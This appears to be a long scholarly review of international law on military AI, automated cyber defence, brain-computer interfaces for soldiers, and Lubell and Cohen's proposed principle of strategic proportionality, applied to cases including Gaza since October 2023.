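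Supporters of the phrase can fairly reply that much of the law of war relies on vague standards, such as "excessive" civilian harm, which lawyers give meaning by applying them to cases. Deeks and colleagues considered necessity and proportionality just as hard to define, but did not suggest giving them up. Their advice also resembles what supporters of human control ask for. They wanted users to know how accurate a system is and what it can't do, and a person to review an automatic response before it went any further. Their criticism is more persuasive as a warning that the phrase settles nothing by itself than as a reason to drop it.

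The three authors also thought that whether a machine may make the final decision to kill someone was a question of ethics and policy, not law. Some lawyers disagree, arguing that IHL is addressed to human beings and requires judgements, especially about proportionality, that only a person can make. Others answer that a commander can make those judgements in advance by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. States have not agreed on a rule, so the authors' description of existing law is defensible. But a treaty could turn the ethical position into law, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly stressed the need for safeguards on military AI, including measures on human judgement and control.

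Deeks and colleagues proposed that an automatic cyber defence system should do the minimum needed to halt an attack and alert someone. They wanted political and military leaders to decide on any wider counter-offensive. This would make escalation less likely, but the software would have to identify the least harmful response, which was one of the things they thought hard to code. A government may also be reluctant to adopt such a limit if it expects its enemy not to. The article quotes a senior Pentagon official's warning that robots that waited for human permission would lose to enemy AI that didn't.

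They argued that a state is responsible when an algorithm it uses goes wrong, just as it is responsible for its soldiers and officials, and can't avoid that responsibility by saying that nobody could have predicted what the software would do. They based much of this argument on due diligence, the duty to test a system beforehand and supervise its use. In a footnote, however, they added that an algorithm, like a person, may "get it wrong" without making the state legally responsible.

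A carefully tested system might still mistake a technical fault for an attack and destroy part of another country's power grid. Despite its diligence, the state would then have used force against a country that did nothing. The International Court of Justice has held that the necessity of self-defence is "strict and objective", which suggests that careful testing would be no excuse, although some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. The article doesn't explain how diligence fits with the court's standard.

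### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

Scholars still write much more about AI on the battlefield than about its part in starting wars. Roscini (2026) sought to fill that gap in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, relying on the 2018 article for several of his main points, including the shortage of past cases. He was more pessimistic about proportionality than Deeks and colleagues, who had suggested that an algorithm able to assess it might be "only a matter of time", because the task resembles the estimates of civilian casualties that armies already make. Roscini doubted that software could weigh the need to repel an attack against the harm done in repelling it, since the two have no common measure.

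Part of this disagreement is out of date. Roscini cites a 2019 Red Cross report to support his view that AI can't reason abstractly, and the 2018 article assumed that someone would have to write the law as a decision tree. Large language models can work from a legal text in ordinary English and argue both sides of a case. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes American agencies exploring AI systems that draw up possible courses of action and advise commanders under pressure. Large language models can also give reasons for their advice, which the neural networks of 2018 generally couldn't, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. Past armed attacks are still scarce, and states still disagree about what the law requires.

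Roscini also raised a danger that the 2018 article hardly considered. The article examined how a machine might help to judge whether an attack is imminent. Some writers have since proposed loosening the imminence requirement itself, arguing that AI can foresee attacks much earlier. If a system predicted that an erratic ruler would eventually invade a neighbour, for example, the neighbour might claim a right to remove him now. Roscini replied that a probability isn't a certainty, and that a long warning gives a state more time to try peaceful means. Lubell's 2015 defence of the imminence requirement supports the same conclusion.

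Better prediction could also make self-defence harder to claim. A state has to judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini thought AI might raise that standard by making more information available. A government whose own system had found a promising peaceful option would then struggle to argue that force was its last resort.

Publicly known systems mostly help armies that are already at war. In Gaza, according to reports that Roscini cites, Israel has used the Gospel to recommend buildings for attack and Lavender to score men from one to a hundred on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lavender reportedly produced false positives in 10 per cent of cases during testing. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerts an operator when a target reaches a particular place, often his home. In Ukraine, software from the American company Palantir combines satellite,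 drone and ground reports into live maps of Russian positions and suggests how to respond.

In all these systems a person can, at least formally, reject the machine's suggestion. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use reported Israeli practice to argue that such tools can still constrain or even exclude "meaningful human involvement" in legally significant decisions. Deeks and colleagues had a similar concern about automation bias, but Dorsey and Bo express theirs in the language of human control that the 2018 article criticised. Much less public evidence exists about whether any government has relied on AI in deciding to start a war, and governments have good reasons to keep that secret.

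### Soldiers connected to computers

Lubell next considered technology that might leave no gap between the machine's advice and the soldier's action. *Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022), a chapter published in 2023, examined military uses of brain-computer interfaces, which pass data between the brain and a machine. Some sit on the scalp like a cap, while others need surgery. Lubell and Al-Khateeb said that most of their scenarios were hypothetical. They wanted to raise the legal problems while engineers could still design the technology to avoid them.

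In one scenario, an AI system analyses what a soldier's eyes take in and detects an enemy the soldier hasn't consciously noticed. It sends a warning straight to the brain, which works like a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", and the soldier turns and fires. Lubell and Al-Khateeb thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to question such a warning, since the system is designed for speed. The soldier might not even be able to distinguish the warning from their own thoughts. If the developers had trained the system on wars in only one part of the world, it might associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy.

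That complicates the legal review that many states must carry out before they adopt a new weapon. Lawyers usually think of a weapon as a tool that carries out a person's intention. An interface of this kind can also influence that intention, which makes it harder to say how far the soldier was responsible for the shot. An interface that only monitored a soldier's health probably wouldn't need such a review. But if commanders could also use it to stimulate the brain and sharpen the soldier's attention, the rules for weapons might apply.

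Another scenario concerns soldiers who control drones by thought. If the enemy jams the signal, it could cause permanent brain damage to anyone nearby who uses an interface, including people with no part in the drone attack. If the enemy instead captures one of these soldiers, IHL protects a prisoner who can no longer fight, but the captors may not know whether this one is still sending data to headquarters or could launch a strike from the cell.

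The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) quotes the chapter on the merging of human and AI capacities. It accepts that an interface might help soldiers to spare civilians, but warns that surgical implants could lead people to treat soldiers as components of a weapon system. Koecke's *Merging man and machine* (2025) assesses the law on weapons that soldiers direct through a neural implant.

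### Teaching and research since 2023

Lubell spoke in Johannesburg in 2016 on autonomous weapons, and in Canada in 2019 on whether new military technology needs new laws. In October 2023 he gave the keynote lecture, "AI in Critical Decisions", at a conference in The Hague on military AI.

He has also supervised doctoral research on the subject. Afonso Seixas Nunes received his doctorate in 2019 for a thesis on accountability for autonomous weapons. Yasmin Afina received hers in July 2025 for a thesis on how IHL bears on the stages of developing AI for targeting. Those stages matter because a commander who receives a system's recommendation can do little about the data its developers chose years earlier. Lubell and Al-Khateeb cited Afina's thesis for their example of ethnic bias before she had finished it.

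Lubell's 2025 grant from the Johns Hopkins laboratory funds work on how the law applies to military use of AI in operations, according to the title the University of Essex gives. This suggests a move from the future technology discussed in the brain-computer chapter to systems that armies already use. His university profile does not yet list a publication from the project.

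## The total civilian harm of a war

### Lawful attacks that add up

An army can obey the rule of proportionality in attack throughout a war and still kill many civilians. Suppose an air force carries out 200 attacks over several months on a town that an armed group holds. Its lawyers expect each attack to kill five civilians, and each target is valuable enough that five deaths would not be excessive. Every attack is lawful, but if the estimates are right, 1,000 civilians die, and IHL never requires anyone to weigh those deaths together against what the bombing has achieved.

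In *Strategic Proportionality*, Lubell and Cohen (2020) argued that *jus ad bellum* often can't limit the total civilian harm of a war, even though its requirement of proportionality in self-defence limits the overall scale of force. Many lawyers apply that requirement mainly to the decision to go to war, which a government makes before it knows how many people will die. States also designed *jus ad bellum* for wars with one another. If the town is in the air force's own country, the UN Charter doesn't require the government to justify using force there.

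Lubell and his co-author Amichai Cohen, who teaches law at Ono Academic College in Israel, also thought that lawyers had come to treat proportionality as if it were the same as necessity. Force is necessary if nothing milder would work, but it is proportionate only if the harm it causes is also acceptable. They give the example of a police officer who can stop a person for a traffic violation only by shooting. The shot is necessary to make the stop but still grossly disproportionate. Lawyers often don't ask whether the harm is acceptable when they assess a war of self-defence. In his standard textbook, Yoram Dinstein accepts that a state may go on to destroy the enemy's army "regardless of the condition of proportionality".

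Older writers thought differently. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez, writing in the early seventeenth century, wanted due proportion at the start of a war, during it and after victory. Lubell and Cohen trace the change to the Napoleonic wars, when states began to fight with all their resources and a limit on total force stopped making sense to them. Lawyers turned to regulating how armies fought, and the modern rules on individual attacks grew out of this.

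Judges had considered the problem of accumulated harm twenty years before the article. Diamond and van Benthem (2026), in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, recall that in January 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might, taken together, breach international law. Five months later, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor disagreed, saying that a series of lawful attacks does not by itself add up to a crime.

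### Strategic proportionality

Lubell and Cohen propose a principle that the overall harm expected from a war must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. It would bind every party to any armed conflict, including armed groups and the side that started the fighting.

The duty would fall on political leaders and the high command. A pilot or a battalion commander can't know enough to judge a whole war, and the law already leaves the decision to go to war with governments. Lubell and Cohen feared that without this duty there would be a "vacuum of responsibility", in which nobody above the level of a single operation has to consider the war's total harm to civilians once leaders have approved it.

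Leaders would have to make the assessment when they first resort to force, and again before approving a weapon or targeting policy that greatly changes the likely harm, such as a new "target bank" (a list of places the air force may strike). They would also keep the balance under review throughout the war. Lubell and Cohen set no timetable, because war cabinets already meet regularly to discuss aims and costs. During the Kosovo campaign, for example, NATO governments argued over whether to step up the bombing, which would probably kill more civilians.

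Besides deaths from bombs, civilian harm includes damage to a country's economy and infrastructure, and the disease that follows, such as the cholera outbreak in Yemen after the Saudi-led coalition's air strikes and blockades. It also includes mental harm, which adding up the harm from individual attacks may miss. Someone who has lived through two years of bombardment may develop a disorder that no single explosion caused, so no single proportionality assessment would have included it.

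The aims are broader than the "concrete and direct military advantage" that counts for one attack. A government could consider the safety of its troops, control of an area, the economic cost of the war and the morale of its own people, including those who live in constant fear of rockets. Lubell and Cohen thought that if a state must count the suffering of enemy civilians, it is only fair to let it count the suffering of its own, so the principle can support continued fighting as well as restrain it.

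The article doesn't explain what makes a strategic aim legitimate, or whether harm already done still counts when weighing harm against that aim. In the invented example, suppose ministers meet after the hundredth attack, with 500 people dead. If they count those deaths, they may have to stop just when a few more strikes would end the war. If they count only deaths still to come, they can approve the second hundred attacks as though the first hundred had never happened, and the original problem returns on a larger scale. The article's wording supports both readings. It refers at one point to the harm a party anticipates, and at another to the effects of the conflict measured against what the party has gained.

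### What the principle would change

The clearest use is in assessing overall casualties. Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza killed more than 2,100 Palestinians, and critics cited the total as proof that Israel had broken the IHL rule on proportionality. Israel answered that each attack was proportionate and that IHL doesn't require an army to assess the aggregate. Lubell and Cohen were troubled because they thought Israel might be right about IHL. In its report on the operation, Israel made a similar argument about self-defence, saying that casualty figures do not "in and of themselves" show that a state used disproportionate force.

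In a civil war, human rights law and the ban on genocide restrict what a government does, but neither limits the total force it uses. The new principle would cover all of the internal conflict in Lubell's 2005 example. Lubell and Cohen saw no moral reason to leave out civil wars, since they have caused much of the suffering of recent decades.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs that may lie unexploded for years, and several major military powers have not joined the 2008 convention banning them. An army outside the convention might use them lawfully in one attack after another while making a region's farmland dangerous for a generation. Strategic proportionality would require leaders to consider that result before releasing the weapon for use, and each attack would still have to satisfy IHL. Lubell and Cohen wanted this higher review for nuclear weapons but not for ordinary ones. They thought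 it made sense of the International Court of Justice's much-criticised 1996 opinion, in which the judges could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Critics accused the court of mixing IHL with *jus ad bellum*, but Lubell and Cohen thought the judges were looking for a limit that neither body of law supplies.

Wars also harm countries that have no part in them, as when Syrian refugees fled to Jordan. A state that pursues an armed group across a border can bring the war to a new country. Lubell set conditions for this in 2010, and he and Cohen later added that the gains must outweigh the harm to the host state and its people. This condition partly answers the objection that the state being bombed has attacked nobody.

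### Whether it is law

Lubell and Cohen call strategic proportionality "at least" *lex ferenda*, or law as it ought to be. As evidence from practice, they note that governments often stop fighting without having won. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 after heavy American and Vietnamese casualties. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and withdrew in 2000 because of its own military losses and the suffering and growing opposition of Lebanese civilians, though it had achieved almost none of its declared goals. India and Pakistan have kept their long conflict limited and still cooperate.

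But these cases don't show that the governments felt legally bound to stop, as a customary rule would require. A government that leaves because its voters won't accept more dead soldiers acts as it would if the principle were binding, so we can't tell from the withdrawal which reason it had. An eighteen-year stay in Lebanon is also weak evidence that governments continually reassess their wars.

Governments' statements about wars they are not fighting are more useful. On 14 July 2006, two days into the war between Israel and Hezbollah, the European Union accused Israel of disproportionate force in Lebanon. Lubell and Cohen think many statements of this kind make sense only if the speakers have something like strategic proportionality in mind. But the EU's statement has simpler explanations. The EU can hardly have been weighing the harm of a whole war after two days, and it may just have been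 comparing Israel's response with the raid that prompted it.

They also point out that courts in many countries weigh the harm of a government's action against its benefit, though they don't offer this as proof of their principle. They acknowledge that it is difficult to show that states accept the principle as law, and that a court might not be able to apply it. They reply that the IHL rule is also subjective but can still be applied in extreme cases. The evidence supports calling the principle *lex ferenda*, but not the suggestion in "at least" that it may already be law.

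### The case that existing law is enough

Other lawyers say proportionality in self-defence already applies until the fighting stops. Lubell and Cohen credit the Israeli scholar Eliav Lieblich with the most detailed discussion of how this would work. Christopher Greenwood and Rosalyn Higgins had earlier applied proportionality to decisions to widen a war, and Judith Gardam had applied it to how long a war may last.

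The most useful evidence for this view comes from Gal Cohen's *Jus ad Bellum Applicability During 'Ongoing Armed Conflicts'* (2025). Gal Cohen, of University College London, is not the Cohen who co-wrote with Lubell. States kept sending the Security Council letters about their use of force during the Vietnam War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Falklands War, which would have been pointless if *jus ad bellum* had stopped applying once fighting began. Gal Cohen also cites the international response to Israel's 2006 operation in Lebanon, an episode that both sides of this argument use as support. The International Law Association's 2018 report likewise weighs the harm of defensive force against the aims of that force.

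Lubell and Amichai Cohen replied that it was unclear whether states accept continuous application, or what it would require of them. The letters are a fair answer to the first point, but the second is harder to dismiss because scholars still disagree about what a state must compare. Some hold that the defender's force may not exceed the effects of the original attack, which is the quantitative reading. Others prefer a "means-end" reading, under which force may not exceed what the defensive purpose requires. This is close to the confusion with necessity that Lubell and Cohen complained of. Existing law also does not cover a purely internal war. A new principle is therefore easiest to justify for civil wars, and hardest to justify for a state that claims self-defence against another state.

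Diamond and van Benthem look for an answer inside IHL. Armies have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, a category much wider than attacks that includes ordering people to leave an area or closing an aid centre before an assault. Diamond and van Benthem argue that this duty, the general protection of civilians from the dangers of military operations and the proportionality rule already give some protection against cumulative mental harm. They also argue that armies must set up a framework to apply these rules. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, writing on Just Security in June 2025, similarly thought constant care requires a commander to know what a population has already suffered before ordering the next attack. She added that the people who developed these rules mostly pictured military decisions as one-offs. A duty of care could make each of the 200 attacks in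 the example less harmful, but a government couldn't use it to judge when the whole campaign had done too much harm.

IHL binds both sides equally, whatever their aims in the war. If lawyers let the justice of a cause affect what an army may do, each side will decide that its own cause permits more. Lubell and Cohen saw this danger and insisted that every attack must still pass the ordinary IHL test, however important the war's aims.

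That protects the rule on attacks, but applying the principle to an aggressor is still a problem. If a state that invades its neighbour has no legitimate aim, any harm it causes is excessive, and the principle adds little to the existing ban on aggression. If the invader may count some of its aims, the law gives weight to the purposes of an illegal war. Lubell and Cohen want the principle to apply whoever began the fighting, so they need to resolve this, but they don't do so in the article.

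### The research project

Since 2023 Lubell has led a £1.5 million project on the subject. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and the American National Science Foundation fund it, according to Duke Law's *Revkin and research team awarded £1.5 million for research on civilian harm*. Essex works with Oxford, Georgetown and Duke universities and the Israel Democracy Institute. Amichai Cohen is one of the investigators, and the team also includes the Oxford political scientist Janina Dill, the Georgetown philosopher David Luban and Duke's Mara Revkin, who has studied civilian harm in the battle to retake Mosul from Islamic State.

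The University of Essex announced the project in June 2023, four months before the Hamas attack of 7 October. At the time, Lubell described a "troubling disparity" between the law's focus on individual attacks and the public's concern with the overall harm of a war, and said that decision-makers needed better guidance. The researchers planned to concentrate on British, American and Israeli practice and on the effects of war in Iraq and Gaza.

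They are interviewing current and former senior military and political leaders in the three countries to find out whether these leaders consider cumulative harm even though no rule clearly requires it. The answers could help with the weakness in the 2020 article, since a minister can say whether a government held back out of legal duty or for some other reason. The team is also doing fieldwork and compiling a public database of state practice. Georgetown Center on National Security's *What We Do* presents the database as part of an effort "to build the case" that decision-makers should consider cumulative harm, so readers will want to check whether the database also records wars in which governments ignored the total.

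Military planners usually think of civilian harm as deaths, injuries and direct damage to property. Participants in a workshop at Georgetown in October 2025 wanted planners to have maps of the systems civilians depend on, so that they could see, for instance, which water pumps and clinics would fail if a strike cut the electricity. The Georgetown Center on National Security reported that former commanders described what they had lacked during operations, and that the group found serious gaps in the existing data. Better maps would help the people who plan attacks, but the 2020 article placed responsibility for the total harm with their political and military superiors, who would need the same information added up across a war.

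The University of Oxford's *Cumulative Civilian Harm in War* lists a framework for assessing and restricting such harm as the project's intended result. In August 2026, three years after the project began, Georgetown still described the framework and a database as under development and was asking for more money.

### Gaza after October 2023

Hamas and its allies killed over 1,200 people in the attack of 7 October 2023 and took 251 hostages. Kreß notes that the Israeli military said it dropped 6,000 bombs on Gaza in the first six days of its response. Two years later, *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford 2025) put the number of people killed directly in Gaza and the West Bank at 68,123, including 1,048 in the West Bank. The Gaza figure comes from the territory's health ministry, which Hamas controls, and doesn't separate civilians from fighters. Crawford cites public health research suggesting that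 it may significantly undercount violent deaths. The ministry's figure also leaves out people who died because hospitals, food supplies or clean water failed.

Israel's stated legal position would leave this total almost unregulated. In a paper issued about a month after the attack, the government argued that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Hamas, so it did not need to analyse the conditions for using force under *jus ad bellum*. Gal Cohen calls this argument "displacement" and finds no other state that has made it about its own war in recent times. Egypt relied on a continuing state of war to restrict shipping through the Suez Canal in 1951, but most states in the Security Council debate, including Israel, rejected the claim. Israel has relied on self-defence in the Council and has not used the displacement argument there.

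The calculation is difficult even if one rejects displacement. The force used in Gaza was plainly far greater than the harm Hamas did on 7 October, though the rockets and the holding of hostages arguably prolonged the original attack. If the force is instead measured against Israel's purpose, much depends on how Israel defines that purpose. In earlier rounds of fighting, Israel said it was stopping rockets. After October 2023 it also spoke of destroying Hamas, an aim that can justify much more force and may never be fully achieved.

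Strategic proportionality has the same weakness, since a larger aim can outweigh more harm. But it would at least have required Israel's leaders to weigh aim against harm again in March 2025, when they ended a ceasefire of almost two months. According to some reports that Gal Cohen cites, Hamas had offered to free all the hostages in return for a permanent ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. If so, the main thing to gain from further fighting was Hamas's removal from power, and the cabinet would have had to weigh that against the expected harm to a population that had already been through seventeen months of war.

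The principle would also avoid some arguments that have slowed the legal debate. The disputes over Palestinian statehood and the occupation of Gaza affect how *jus ad bellum* applies. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic concluded early in the war that this body of law was "of little practical use" there. Kreß accepts that the difficulties are serious but objects to using them as a reason to set aside the prohibition on force. In 2020, Lubell and Amichai Cohen had used Israel's repeated wars with Hamas as an example of a conflict that the traditional test doesn't fit. Their own test requires only that an armed conflict exist.

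States have given the principle limited support. Gal Cohen counted only five states in the Security Council debates of 2023 and 2024 that accepted Israel's right of self-defence and at least implied that Israel had gone too far, and four more in the General Assembly. Many others spoke of proportionality, but few clearly meant the limit on the war as a whole. Western governments became more critical after the fighting resumed. In May 2025 the leaders of Britain, France and Canada reaffirmed their support for Israel's right to defend its people and called its latest escalation "wholly disproportionate", without saying which rule of proportionality they meant.
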